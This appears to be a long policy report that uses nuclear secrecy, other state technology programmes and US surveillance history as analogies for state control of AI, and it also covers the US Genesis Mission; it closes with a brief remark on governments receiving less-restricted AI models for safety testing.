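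Bernard Baruch, the financier whom Truman chose to negotiate, presented an amended version to the United Nations in June. He had added "immediate and certain" punishment for violations and barred members of the Security Council from vetoing it. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), the United States would destroy its bombs only after the authority could ensure that no other country was able to build one. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries instead ban nuclear weapons first and then discuss how to enforce the ban.

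Each government wanted the other to take the first risk. Baruch's plan required the Soviet Union to give up its chance of a bomb while America still had several, and Gromyko's required America to give up its bombs before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was building. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, neither government showed any inclination to change its position over the next six months. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the Soviet Union had a veto in the Security Council, so the plan went no further.

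A more generous American offer would probably have failed too. Documents in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* show that Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international inspection in November 1946. But he had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said decades later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. Because the Soviet Union rejected the plan, nobody can know whether the United States would have destroyed its stockpile.

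### The Oppenheimer hearing and the radiation experiments

The 1946 Act required the FBI to investigate the "character, associations, and loyalty" of people with access to Restricted Data. In December 1953 the Commission suspended Oppenheimer's security clearance. He had chaired its main scientific advisory committee, which in 1949 opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. He also had old ties to Communists and had lied to security officers in 1943 about an approach on behalf of the Soviet Union.

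A three-member board heard the case in April and May 1954. It found Oppenheimer loyal and discreet but voted two to one against restoring his clearance, partly because the majority found his conduct over the hydrogen bomb disturbing. The day before the clearance was due to expire, the Commission ruled against him by four votes to one, citing his character and associations rather than his conduct over the bomb.

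The government had to be able to deny secrets to people it could not trust, and Oppenheimer's lies gave it some reason to doubt him. But the Commission had known about most of his past when it cleared him in 1947, so the later dispute over the hydrogen bomb probably influenced the decision to reopen his case. The hearing was also unfair. The FBI listened to his conversations with his lawyers, who could not see some of the classified documents that the Commission's lawyer used against him. The Energy Department annulled the decision against him in 2022 because the process was flawed, but other advisers had long since seen that they could lose their access for giving unwelcome advice. Secrecy made the loss of such advice more damaging, because few people outside the government knew enough to make the same arguments.

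Secrecy also hid the government's experiments on people. In January 1994 President Clinton set up an advisory committee to investigate radiation experiments from 1944 to 1974. According to the Department of Energy, the committee's October 1995 report found that the government had conducted several thousand. Most used small amounts of radioactive tracers and probably did no physical harm. Others were much worse. Between 1945 and 1947, doctors injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium to learn how long the body retained it. They wanted to set safe limits for workers, but they did not explain this to the patients.

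Officials kept some of this secret for reasons other than national security. A 1947 Commission memo ordered staff to classify documents on human experiments that might damage public opinion or lead to lawsuits. The Los Angeles Times (1995) reported the committee's finding that the agencies had broken research rules of the time and later concealed information to avoid embarrassment and legal liability. The government waited until 1994 to disclose full details of 250 deliberate releases of radiation near Pueblo Indian lands in New Mexico.

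Doctors outside the nuclear programme also experimented on patients without proper consent in those years, so secrecy did not cause all the abuse. It mainly delayed the remedies, and by 1995 many of the patients and doctors were dead. People who did not know what had happened to them could not sue, and Congress could not punish officials for experiments it had not heard about.

### The dual mandate and the 1974 division

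The Atomic Energy Commission had a dual mandate to promote nuclear technology and regulate its safety. The 1946 Act required it to assist private research and set safety standards, but these duties seldom conflicted because there was no private nuclear industry yet. In 1954 Congress allowed companies to own reactors under licence. The Soviet Union had tested a thermonuclear device the previous year, which made extreme secrecy less useful, according to the encyclopedia article *Atomic Energy Acts*. The Commission now had to persuade companies to build reactors and also decide whether those reactors were safe.

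The conflict soon became obvious. In 1956 the Commission's own safety advisers said they did not have enough evidence that a proposed reactor near Detroit, Fermi 1, could run safely on its site. The Commission approved construction anyway and tried to keep their report from the public. Congress responded the next year by requiring the advisers to publish their reports on reactor applications. Part of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966, though nobody was hurt. An agency whose success depended on new reactors had a strong reason to approve this one despite its advisers' doubts, though the accident does not prove that the Commission did so to please industry.

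In 1974 Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission. Its licensing work went to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and its weapons and research programmes went to an agency that later became part of the Energy Department. This separated promotion from regulation for civilian reactors. But the new regulator did not license the government's weapons plants, so the agency that ran them still supervised their safety. Plants at Hanford and elsewhere had leaked large amounts of radioactive waste. Congress did not create an outside safety board for the weapons plants until 1988, 14 years after it gave companies an independent regulator, and that board can only make recommendations.

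### Two readings of the nuclear record

Supporters of state control can point to two successes. No American company or private citizen has ever owned an atomic bomb, and no American commander has used one without the president's authority. The 1946 Act did much to secure the first by making private production illegal before a private industry existed. Military discipline, locks on the weapons and some luck also contributed to the second. Critics can point to the radiation experiments and the Oppenheimer hearing, in which officials used secrecy or security rules for purposes other than protecting the country. They can add that Congress still has no part in deciding whether to launch a nuclear attack.

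Both readings are compatible, because the bomb's defenders mostly describe who could use the weapon and its critics mostly describe who could find out what the government was doing. Control required some secrecy, since a government that publishes bomb designs will not keep its monopoly for long. But the Commission could have told hospital patients what was in their injections without exposing the designs. A state that keeps a dangerous technology secret could therefore avoid many of these abuses by letting outsiders decide which secrets are needed for safety.

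The bomb did not entrench the people who controlled it, at least in the United States. Every president since 1945 has had the power to destroy foreign cities, yet presidents have lost elections, and Nixon resigned. This offers only limited reassurance about AI, because a president cannot use a nuclear weapon to win an election, find a journalist's source or replace an uncooperative official. A frontier AI model might help a leader do all three.

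### What carries over to AI

AI began in private firms, whereas the American government had almost no private owners to displace when it took control of the bomb. Hastings-Woodhouse contrasts AI with nuclear weapons, space exploration and telecommunications, in which the state was involved much earlier. A government that wanted an American AI monopoly would now have to take models and computers from companies with shareholders and persuade the companies' researchers to stay. It also could not hide the technology's existence the way Roosevelt did, because hundreds of millions of people already use AI.

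A government could still keep its own AI secret. Grogan predicts a lasting division between commercial AI and classified AI, which would be built on different data and have abilities the public could not see or measure. The classified work would resemble the Manhattan Project much more than the present industry does. It might be easier to conceal, since a few thousand people could adapt an existing model, while Groves needed a workforce the size of a city. Large new data centres would attract attention, but people might not know what the computers inside were doing.

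Copying is harder to prevent with AI than it was with the bomb. Stolen designs saved the Soviet Union time, but it still had to produce plutonium before it could test its first bomb in 1949, four years after the first American test. Nuclear Secrecy cites estimates that about 600,000 people worked on the Soviet bomb. A thief with stolen model weights would have no comparable work to do. The 1946 system of owning and counting every gram of plutonium has no close equivalent for a file. Tracking the largest chip clusters would do little about models already copied.

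A born-secret rule for AI would also cover far more than its drafters intended. In 1946 the government held most of the important knowledge about bombs, but AI researchers have published many of their methods. A rule covering all data on training powerful models would make ordinary university work a crime. A narrower rule for weights and a few dangerous techniques would do less damage, but someone outside the agency enforcing it would still need to stop officials from expanding it.

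Civilian use makes a state monopoly much harder to impose and maintain. Almost nobody lost a service when Congress banned private production of plutonium, and even then lawmakers relaxed the monopoly after eight years, partly to develop nuclear power. A similar ban on frontier models would immediately affect hospitals, programmers and schools. The public therefore has a reason to resist a complete takeover, but the government also has a reason to leave ordinary services alone and keep only the most capable models for itself.

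## Other state technology programmes compared

The atomic bomb was unusually secret and had no private industry behind it, so it may be a poor guide to what states usually do with new technology. The table compares seven other programmes on the same five questions.

| Programme | Who controlled it | Secrecy | Did it meet its aim? | Who gained access | Effect on those in power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
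| ARPANET (US, 1969–1990) | A Defense Department research agency | Mostly open | Yes | Military-funded researchers, then other universities, then the public through later networks | None visible |
| GPS (US, from 1973) | Defense Department | Open, with an encrypted military signal | Yes | Anyone with a receiver, at full civilian accuracy from 2000 | More military power abroad, none visible at home |
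| Human Genome Project (1990–2003) | US health and energy agencies, with foreign partners | Open | Yes | Anyone | None visible |
| Fifth Generation (Japan, 1982–1992) | Trade and industry ministry | Open | Mostly not | Anyone | None visible |
| Strategic Computing Initiative (US, 1983–1993) | The agency behind ARPANET | Mostly open | In part | Researchers and military contractors | None visible |
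| OGAS (Soviet Union, proposed in the 1960s) | Disputed between ministries | Partly secret | No, never built as planned | Nobody | Ministries kept their authority |
| Biopreparat (Soviet Union, from 1973) | A nominally civilian agency working for the military | Extreme | It developed weapons, but no army used them | The military and selected scientists | None visible |

### Three programmes that reached the public

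The Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), the Defense Department's office for long-range research, built ARPANET so that researchers could share expensive computers. Its engineers circulated their design notes freely. In 1983 the network adopted TCP/IP, a set of rules for exchanging data between networks that anyone could use for free. Later that year the Defense Department moved its operational traffic to a separate network, MILNET, and so had less reason to restrict ARPANET. The National Science Foundation, a civilian agency, then built a larger network for universities, and commercial providers had taken over its traffic by 1995.

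ARPANET's openness did not rule out misuse. In 1975, NBC News reported that the army had used the network to send files on American protesters, though the Defense Department disputed this. But anyone could build another network with the same protocols without the department's permission, so the department could not have kept the technology to itself for long.

The Defense Department has kept far more control over GPS, its satellite navigation system. President Reagan promised civilians free use of it in 1983, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed off course. To stop enemies from using the civilian signal to aim weapons, the department then deliberately degraded it, leaving errors of up to about 100 metres. This also caused problems for the government. In the 1991 Gulf War the military switched the degradation off because many American soldiers were carrying civilian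 receivers. The Coast Guard later spent money on radio stations that broadcast corrections for the errors the department had introduced.

President Clinton ended the deliberate degradation of civilian GPS signals in May 2000, and civilian receivers immediately became up to ten times more accurate. By then the military had shown that it could deny the signal to users in a particular region, so it had less need for the restriction. The US government still owns the satellites. Russia, China and the European Union run their own systems, partly to avoid depending on American decisions.

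The Human Genome Project made its data public, and nobody could make it private again. In 1996 its leading laboratories agreed in Bermuda to publish each stretch of DNA longer than 1,000 bases, the chemical letters of the genetic code, within 24 hours of sequencing it. A private company, Celera, announced in 1998 that it would sequence the genome too, and began the work in 1999. People could view Celera's data for free but could not redistribute it, and companies had to negotiate a licence to use it commercially. Each gene stayed restricted only until the public project had sequenced it too, and by 2003 the project had sequenced them all.

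In *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (2013), the economist Heidi Williams compared genes that Celera had sequenced first with genes that were public from the start, counting later scientific papers and diagnostic tests. Celera's restrictions reduced this later work by 20 to 30 per cent, and the gap persisted after they ended. To check whether the gap arose because public laboratories had sequenced the most promising genes first, Williams also followed Celera's genes over time. Research on them increased once they became public.

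Not every restriction reduces later research. Sampat and Williams (2019) found that, on average, patents on human genes had no important effect on later research. Patents require the owner to publish the invention, whereas Celera's contracts restricted the data itself. The comparison supports early publication more than state control, because a company could have followed the Bermuda rules and a government could have broken them.

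GPS users are much like people who use an AI model through its developer's service, while the published genome is closer to an open-weight model. A state's promise of public access to its AI would therefore mean little unless the state specified which kind of access it would give.

### Two attempts at machine intelligence

Japan's Fifth Generation project was one of two programmes in this comparison that tried to build AI. The Ministry of International Trade and Industry launched it in 1982 to make computers that could reason from stored knowledge and understand ordinary language, and spent more than ¥50 billion (about $400 million) on it over ten years. Its researchers built machines for logic programming, in which a programmer supplies facts and rules and the computer draws conclusions from them. The machines worked, but ordinary processors improved so quickly that few customers wanted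 special ones, and the project fell far short of its goals for language. In 1992 the ministry offered the software free to anyone, including foreigners, but few people took it.

The Strategic Computing Initiative was partly an American response. ARPA, by then renamed DARPA, spent about $1 billion on it over the next decade. To attract military support, the agency promised a driverless vehicle for the army, an automated assistant for fighter pilots and a battle management system for the navy. The vehicle could follow a road slowly but had trouble when the light changed. In their history *Strategic Computing* (2002), Alex Roland and Philip Shiman conclude that the programme failed to produce machine intelligence but advanced several of the technologies it needed, including parallel computing.

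These failures are evidence that a determined government can spend heavily on AI and still back the wrong approach. They are weaker evidence that companies would have done better, because many private firms bet on similar technology in the 1980s and went bankrupt. We can learn almost nothing about entrenchment from them, because neither government ended up with a system powerful enough to help anyone stay in office.

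### OGAS and Biopreparat

In the early 1960s the Ukrainian computer scientist Viktor Glushkov proposed OGAS, a network that would collect economic data from factories across the Soviet Union and help planners manage production. He wanted a central computer in Moscow, about 200 regional centres and some 20,000 local terminals. An army engineer, Anatoly Kitov, had already suggested letting civilian planners share the military's computers. The Communist Party expelled him and he lost his post.

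In October 1970, the Politburo, the Soviet Union's top leadership, considered Glushkov's plan for a national computer network. According to Benjamin Peters's *How Not to Network a Nation* (2016), the finance minister opposed the full network, which would have strengthened the rival Central Statistical Administration, and the Politburo approved only a reduced version. Ministries then built separate computer systems that mostly could not exchange data.

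OGAS is a poor example of the political replacement effect, in which rulers block a useful innovation because they might lose power. The Soviet Union's top leaders had little to fear from a network that would have given them more information about their own economy. The officials who resisted it were defending their ministries. The project's cost and doubtful technology also counted against it, and factory managers who already sent false figures on paper could have sent them through the network too.

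Biopreparat met much less resistance because few people knew what it did. The Soviet Union set it up in 1973, a year after signing the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development and production of such weapons. The agency employed tens of thousands of people and appeared to make vaccines and other medical products, but its secret laboratories developed antibiotic-resistant strains of plague and anthrax. The treaty had no inspection system, and some Soviet officials assumed that the Americans were cheating too.

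The British government learned the scale of the programme in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected. An earlier warning came in 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk that was not part of Biopreparat and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia admitted the leak only in 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

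Biopreparat, the secret Soviet biological weapons programme, shows that a treaty does little to restrain a state when nobody can inspect its laboratories. It is poor evidence that states entrench existing power, because the weapons did not help Soviet leaders against their own citizens and could not deter foreign enemies who did not know about them.

### The selection problem

Any list of well-known state technology programmes will include too few ordinary disappointments, because people mostly remember the triumphs and disasters. They remember ARPANET because it led to the internet, and Biopreparat because it was a scandal. Few remember Britain's Alvey Programme, a research effort of about £350 million that was a response to Japan's Fifth Generation project.

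Secret programmes are even harder to sample. Suppose a government runs 100 of them and 20 are abusive. If outsiders learn about ten of the abusive programmes through leaks and lawsuits, but only five of the harmless ones, two-thirds of the programmes they know about will be abusive, although the true share is one in five. Outsiders can also underestimate the share, because officials who are breaking the law have the strongest reason to destroy records.

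Some harmless or successful secrets come out, but slowly. In the early 1970s, mathematicians at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, worked out the principles of public-key cryptography, which now protects online payments. The agency did not disclose this until 1997, long after American academics had discovered and published the same methods.

This problem particularly affects the entrenchment argument. Historians know as much as they do about OGAS and Biopreparat partly because former officials talked and some archives opened after the Soviet Union fell. A government that had successfully used technology to stay in power would still control its archives, so the absence of such a government from the table is weaker evidence against the argument than it seems.

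### Features that might explain the outcomes

Military control does not explain much of the difference in harm between these programmes. The Defense Department paid for ARPANET, GPS and Strategic Computing, and civilians benefited from all three to some degree. Biopreparat also served the military, but unlike the American programmes, it was secret enough to keep out courts, journalists and foreign inspectors. The most secret programme in the table was also the most harmful, which is consistent with the nuclear experiments on patients. But this is only one programme, and its weapons would have been dangerous even without the secrecy.

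Rival centres of power had mixed effects. Competition from Celera pushed the public genome project to work faster, and civilian agencies pressed the Pentagon for a better GPS signal. In the Soviet Union, rivalry between ministries stopped a computer network that might have been useful. How rivals could compete may matter more than how many there were. The American rivals could build something of their own or appeal to Congress, while the Soviet ministries competed mainly by obstructing each other.

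Publication rules seem to affect who benefits from a technology more than whether it works. ARPANET, the genome project and the Fifth Generation project all shared their results, but the Fifth Generation project still failed. When a technology succeeds, publication makes it harder for officials to keep it for themselves.

Seven cases are too few to separate these explanations. Four yes-or-no features can combine in 16 ways, so most combinations have no example. The lack of a clear case of entrenchment is also weak evidence that state technology programmes do not entrench rulers, because only six of the programmes went ahead. Even if 30 per cent of all such programmes entrenched rulers, a random sample of six would include no such case about 12 per cent of the time, and this sample is far from random. None of the technologies could do the work of the officials, police and soldiers on whom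 a ruler depends, which is an important difference from AI.

### The Genesis Mission

The United States now has a state-led AI programme, the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order on 24 November 2025. The order, printed in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), compares the programme in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project. The programme is meant to speed up scientific research with AI. The Secretary of Energy runs it under the general leadership of the president's science adviser, and Darío Gil, the Energy Department's under secretary for science, is its director.

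The order required the department to build a platform combining its supercomputers, federal scientific data and AI models, and to propose within 60 days at least 20 scientific challenges. Outside researchers must pass vetting and follow rules on classified information. The Secretary reports on progress to the president every year, but the order does not require a report to Congress or the public.

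The US Energy Department chose 26 challenges for its Genesis Mission. IFP's *Picking the right challenges for Genesis Mission*, an analysis from a Washington think tank, argues that the department should concentrate on a few with measurable results, because the Manhattan Project had one goal. The list has since grown to 33, including faster design of weapons components, according to FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* (2026).

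*Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (Zhang, 2025) reports that the first round of federal funding for the Genesis Mission, in December 2025, was $320 million, largely for national laboratories. In July 2026 the Department of Energy awarded $250 million to 278 teams (FedScoop, *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform*). It awarded another $159 million to 12 larger projects in October, and its *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) reports 297 projects in the first year.

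*Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2026) gives the largest federal figure, which covers more than 15 agencies. This is over 50 times the $100 million federal contribution that iXBT reported, but it is unclear how much of the money is new, because the agencies are contributing datasets and facilities as well as funds, and IFP found that most of the Energy Department's early spending came from its regular budget. The mission also has a large military component, as the Defense Department expects to commit more than $1.5 billion over two years.

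Both chambers of Congress rejected a request for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's new AI and quantum office, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. A Senate draft instead offered up to about $467.8 million for the Genesis Mission's work, and a stopgap law kept the department at 2026 funding levels until 11 December.

The administration also proposed cutting other research. Its 2027 budget would cut funding for the department's Office of Science by 13 per cent, according to FedScoop's *Energy needs ‘a lot more’ funding to reach Genesis Mission goals*. *Trump’s $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* (Liu, 2026) quotes a former Biden official who welcomed the mission but worried about a proposed 55 per cent cut to the NSF, the agency that helped to open up ARPANET's successors. Gil disputes reports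 that his office is diverting research funds to the mission (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*).

Eleven companies pledged $2.4 billion to the Genesis Mission in October 2026. MeriTalk's *Tech Giants Commit $2.4B in AI, Computing Resources to Genesis Mission* lists $1 billion from Nvidia, $500 million from AMD, $200 million from OpenAI, $150 million each from Anthropic and Google, and smaller pledges from six others. The pledges are AI tools and computing time, which may cost the companies much less than the stated value. The Straits Times' *Trump secures US$2.4 billion AI pledge as he honours tech executives* reports that nobody has explained how the companies will reserve computing power for scientists when paying customers also want it.

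At the same event, Trump gave national medals to the heads of Nvidia, AMD and several other technology companies. All the recipients had given money to Trump or Republican causes, according to Mother Jones' *Trump calls on AI to speed up science* (2026). This is a reason to watch for favouritism, but the administration also suspended Microsoft from a visa programme hours before Trump honoured its chief executive.

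The first result came from the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains US nuclear weapons. NNSA (2026) announced that its laboratories had used AI to help design Aires Tide, an experimental flight test vehicle, and had dropped it twice from 32,000 feet in May. The agency says this was 15 times cheaper and seven times faster than traditional manufacturing, but its announcement does not identify the vehicle it used for comparison.

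Gil has also described civilian gains. In POWER's *The Genesis Mission*, he says that AI models trained on fusion simulations can make predictions thousands of times faster than the simulations, and that a model of the electricity grid speeds up some calculations a hundredfold. Many of the challenges grew out of projects already under way at the laboratories, so the gains are not all due to the mission. The platform debuted publicly in July in a pre-recorded video, which disappointed some of the audience.

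It is too early to judge the mission by its main aim of doubling the productivity of American research within a decade. Other targets will be easier to check. Axios' *What's next for the Genesis Mission* (2026) reports that Gil wants quantum computers that are not prone to errors by 2028 and commercially viable fusion plants in the 2030s. Political pressure could change these priorities and impose deadlines poorly suited to research. A column in Townhall, for example, urged Trump to aim the mission at curing cancer before his term ends.

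So far the government is mainly a funder and customer in this programme. It is building specialised scientific models, but it relies on private companies for the most capable general ones, and it still needs Congress for money. The mission therefore gives the president much less control over frontier AI than the comparison with the Manhattan Project suggests. The weapons work deserves closer attention because outsiders will find it hardest to examine. Gil wants a bipartisan law to make the mission permanent, according to Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026). Congress could use that law to require that it also receive the reports that the executive order sends only to the president.

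## When access granted for protection is used for other ends

A government can gain power over technology by getting access to systems that private companies run. Police need access to telephone networks to tap suspects' calls, and safety testers need access to AI models to look for dangers. Overseer misuse begins when officials use this access for other purposes.

The same access usually serves good and bad purposes equally well. An agency that can read a suspected spy's messages can also read a journalist's, and one that finds a flaw in popular software can report it or exploit it. Agencies have good reasons to keep their targets and methods secret, but secrecy also stops the journalist from learning about the surveillance and challenging it in court. Outsiders may also steal the access, so it can do harm even if every official behaves properly.

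### The Church Committee and the surveillance court

In 1975 the US Senate set up a committee under Frank Church, an Idaho Democrat, to investigate the intelligence agencies. The committee interviewed about 800 witnesses and reviewed 110,000 documents, according to the Senate's history of the inquiry. The Church Committee's *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976) describes several programmes that began with a plausible security purpose and grew far beyond it.

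Military censors read international telegrams during the Second World War. Afterwards, under Project SHAMROCK, the main telegraph companies secretly kept giving the government copies. The Levin Center's *Frank Church and the Church Committee* (2021) explains that the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign communications, passed material from the telegrams to other agencies. In the 1960s, NSA analysts began looking for the names of Americans on a watch list, many of whom opposed the Vietnam War. Documents released in 2013 showed that the list had included Church himself.

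The CIA's mail programme grew in a similar way. Postal officials agreed to let the agency examine the outsides of letters to and from the Soviet Union, but its officers soon began opening them. They opened nearly a quarter of a million between 1953 and 1973.

Attorney General Robert Kennedy approved a wiretap on Martin Luther King in 1963 because the FBI suspected one of King's advisers of being a Communist. The FBI also hid microphones in King's hotel rooms and used what it learned about his private life to try to discredit him. In 1964 it sent him a recording and an anonymous letter that he took as a suggestion that he kill himself.

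Some of this surveillance served the people in office. At President Johnson's request, FBI agents monitored civil rights activists at the 1964 Democratic convention and reported to the White House. Johnson won that year's election so easily that the reports almost certainly didn't decide it. The episode is good evidence that a president will use security agencies for political advantage, but not that doing so keeps presidents in power. The committee found abuses under presidents of both parties from Franklin Roosevelt onwards, so changes of government did not end them.

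Congress responded in 1978 with the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA). The Act created a court, and the government must show it probable cause that a target inside the United States is a foreign power or its agent before spying on them for foreign intelligence (Congressional Research Service, *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act*, 2025).

The court normally hears only the government's side. From 1979 to 2012 it refused 11 of roughly 34,000 applications, which critics took as proof that it approved anything. Its presiding judge replied in 2013 that about a quarter of applications over three months had changed substantially after the court raised questions. We can't tell from either figure how many applications the court should have refused, because nobody argued against them. Since 2015 Congress has required the court to consider appointing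 outside lawyers in cases that raise new legal questions.

### Bulk telephone records

After the 11 September 2001 attacks, the Bush administration collected communications in bulk without going through the court, because it considered FISA's procedures too burdensome. From 2006 the court approved one part of this, the collection of Americans' telephone records under Section 215 of the Patriot Act. The records included the numbers, times and lengths of calls but not what people said. In June 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked an order that revealed the programme.

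Analysts were supposed to start from a phone number they had reason to link to terrorism, and could then examine its contacts up to three steps away. If each number has 75 new contacts, the first step reaches 75 numbers, the second 5,625 and the third 421,875, so a single well-founded suspicion could expose the records of hundreds of thousands of people.

The NSA's director told Congress in 2013 that its surveillance programmes had helped prevent more than 50 terrorist attacks. The public could not check this claim, but the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board could, because its members were allowed to read the classified evidence. *Statement of David Medine* (Medine, 2014) describes the board, which he chaired, as an independent agency within the executive branch. The board reported in January 2014 that the NSA's telephone records programme had "shown minimal value" against terrorism.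 It found no case in which the records made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation, and only one case in seven years in which they had arguably helped identify an unknown suspect.

The board also concluded that the programme went beyond what the statute allowed, as the law firm Hunton reported at the time. Two of the board's five members disagreed with that legal conclusion. Later that year the board found that a different programme, under Section 702 of FISA, had helped to uncover terrorist plots, so it was not simply hostile to surveillance. Congress ended the NSA's bulk collection of telephone records in 2015 and left the records with the telephone companies.

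### FBI searches under Section 702

Section 702, which Congress added to FISA in 2008, lets agencies make American communications companies hand over the messages of foreigners abroad. The surveillance court approves the general procedures once a year but does not approve each target. There were about 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), an article on the news site anoni.net. Agencies also collect the messages Americans send to targets, and the FBI can search the collection for a particular American without a warrant.

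In April 2022 the court found that the FBI had made more than 278,000 improper searches. The people whose data it searched included participants in the George Floyd protests, people with alleged links to the 6 January 2021 attack on the Capitol, and 19,000 donors to a congressional candidate, according to Lawfare's *FISA Court’s Section 702 Opinion and Memo, Explained*. The following year's opinion described improper searches for a US senator and for a state judge who had complained to the FBI about a police chief, according to EPIC's *Newly Released FISC Opinion Reveals FBI Improperly Searched for U.S. Senator* (2023).

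Many of the 278,000 improper searches happened because FBI staff misunderstood the rules. Some staff searched Section 702 data unintentionally, because the software included it by default. When the FBI required them to select that data deliberately, the total number of searches fell by about half. The figure therefore doesn't measure political spying, but donors and protesters were among the people searched, and careless use of a secret database exposes them just as malicious use would.

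The rules then became stricter. Under a law passed in 2024, FBI staff need approval from a supervisor or lawyer before searching for an American, and usually from the deputy director if the person is a politician or journalist. FBI searches for Americans fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024. They then rose by about a third to 7,413 in 2025, which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence called a slight increase.

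These totals may be too low. In March 2026 the court reportedly objected to filters that let analysts reach Americans' messages without the approvals and records the law requires. The government had until 13 September to publish the opinion or a summary, but had done neither by late October, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*. The Justice Department's inspector general had put the FBI's compliance at 98.6 per cent for the year to April 2025. At that rate, about 100 searches in 2025 would have broken the rules. The Brennan Center, which campaigns for a warrant requirement, argues that the reported improvement is unreliable because officials did not audit searches made with the filters.

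Congress let Section 702 lapse on 12 June 2026, a day after the House rejected a short extension by 218 votes to 198. Democrats had refused to support one while Bill Pulte, a housing official and Trump loyalist, was acting intelligence director. Withholding a surveillance power because of who would control it is how a legislature is supposed to check the executive, but the lapse had little immediate effect. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that existing court orders stay in force until they expire, and the current authorisation runs until 17 March 2027.

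According to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*, the new intelligence director, Jay Clayton, testified in November that the lapse had not substantially reduced collection. He still wanted a quick renewal because companies might stop cooperating. The surveillance court can compel them while the orders last, so this worry becomes much more serious after March.

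The case for renewing Section 702 is substantial. The government says that more than 60 per cent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on it, though people without access to the briefing cannot check the figure. Sledge (2026) reports in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that senior Democrats on the intelligence committees also want to renew it before the new Congress meets. Their opponents want Congress to require a warrant before anyone searches the collected data for an American's communications. In February 2025 a federal court became the first to rule that the Constitution already requires a warrant for some of these searches. By March 2026 the case was under appeal, according to the Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement*. A warrant rule would leave the collection in place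 and would not protect foreigners, but someone outside the FBI would decide whether to allow a search.

### Access that weakened security for everyone

The surveillance court can discipline the FBI but not a foreign intelligence service that breaks into the same system. Engineers have therefore long objected to building in weaknesses for official use, however honest the officials are.

In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls while letting police with legal authority decode them. Two federal agencies would each hold half of every chip's key, so neither could listen alone. The following year Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could keep the encryption while defeating the official access. Few people wanted a telephone whose key the government held, and the administration gave up on the chip within a few years. Nobody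 is known to have misused Clipper, and its failure mainly showed how hard it is to design access that works only for the intended people.

Dual EC was a more serious case because its official access was hidden. It was a method for generating the random numbers that computers use to make encryption keys, and anyone who can predict those numbers may be able to read the encrypted messages. The American standards agency, NIST, approved it in 2006 with strong support from the NSA. In 2007 two Microsoft researchers showed that whoever chose certain values in the standard could have kept a secret that let them predict its output. Documents leaked in 2013 strongly suggested that the NSA had done this, and NIST withdrew the method.

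By then, someone else had exploited the design. In 2015 the network equipment maker Juniper Networks found unauthorised code in its firewalls. Researchers concluded that an intruder had replaced one of the Dual EC values in 2012, apparently to decode customers' traffic. Changing the value let the intruder use the same weakness without knowing the NSA's secret.

NIST also lost some of its reputation for independence. The law required it to consult the NSA, which had expertise in cryptography, but users could no longer assume that the NSA's advice was meant to protect them. A public body that tests AI could similarly lose developers' trust if they suspected that its security advice served another agency's operations.

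The NSA has two conflicting jobs, protecting American systems and breaking into foreign ones. For years it reportedly used a flaw in Microsoft Windows without telling Microsoft. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the NSA's tool for exploiting the flaw in April 2017. The following month, an attack called WannaCry used the tool to spread across about 150 countries, locking people's files and demanding payment. It disrupted at least 80 of England's 236 National Health Service trusts. The US and British governments blamed North Korea for the attack.

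The NSA was only partly responsible for WannaCry. Microsoft had issued a patch in March, apparently after a warning from the agency, but many organisations had not installed it. An earlier warning would have given them more time, but the NSA would have lost a valuable source of intelligence. Agency officials made that choice, though the risk fell partly on hospitals they did not run.

Telephone companies build interception systems into their networks to carry out lawful wiretaps. In 2004 and 2005, intruders secretly turned on the interception software in Vodafone's Greek network and tapped about 100 telephones, including the prime minister's. Greek investigators later suspected American intelligence, but no court has convicted anyone.

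A 1994 law also requires American telephone companies to be able to carry out court-ordered wiretaps. In 2024 US officials disclosed that Chinese hackers known as Salt Typhoon had broken into several of the largest companies and copied information about some of these court-ordered requests. A foreign government could use such information to learn which of its spies the FBI was watching. The hackers also took other data and apparently got in through ordinary security weaknesses, so removing the wiretap systems would not have stopped the whole attack. But the law had required the companies to create a particularly valuable target, and the hackers found it. American officials then advised people to use encrypted messaging, although other officials had argued for years that encryption obstructed police work.

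### AI models that governments receive

Governments now obtain AI models with fewer restrictions than the public versions, as the UK AI Security Institute did from OpenAI. Testers need these versions because a model that refuses to answer does not show what it could do if someone broke its safeguards. But these versions are also more useful for attacking computer networks, whoever uses them.

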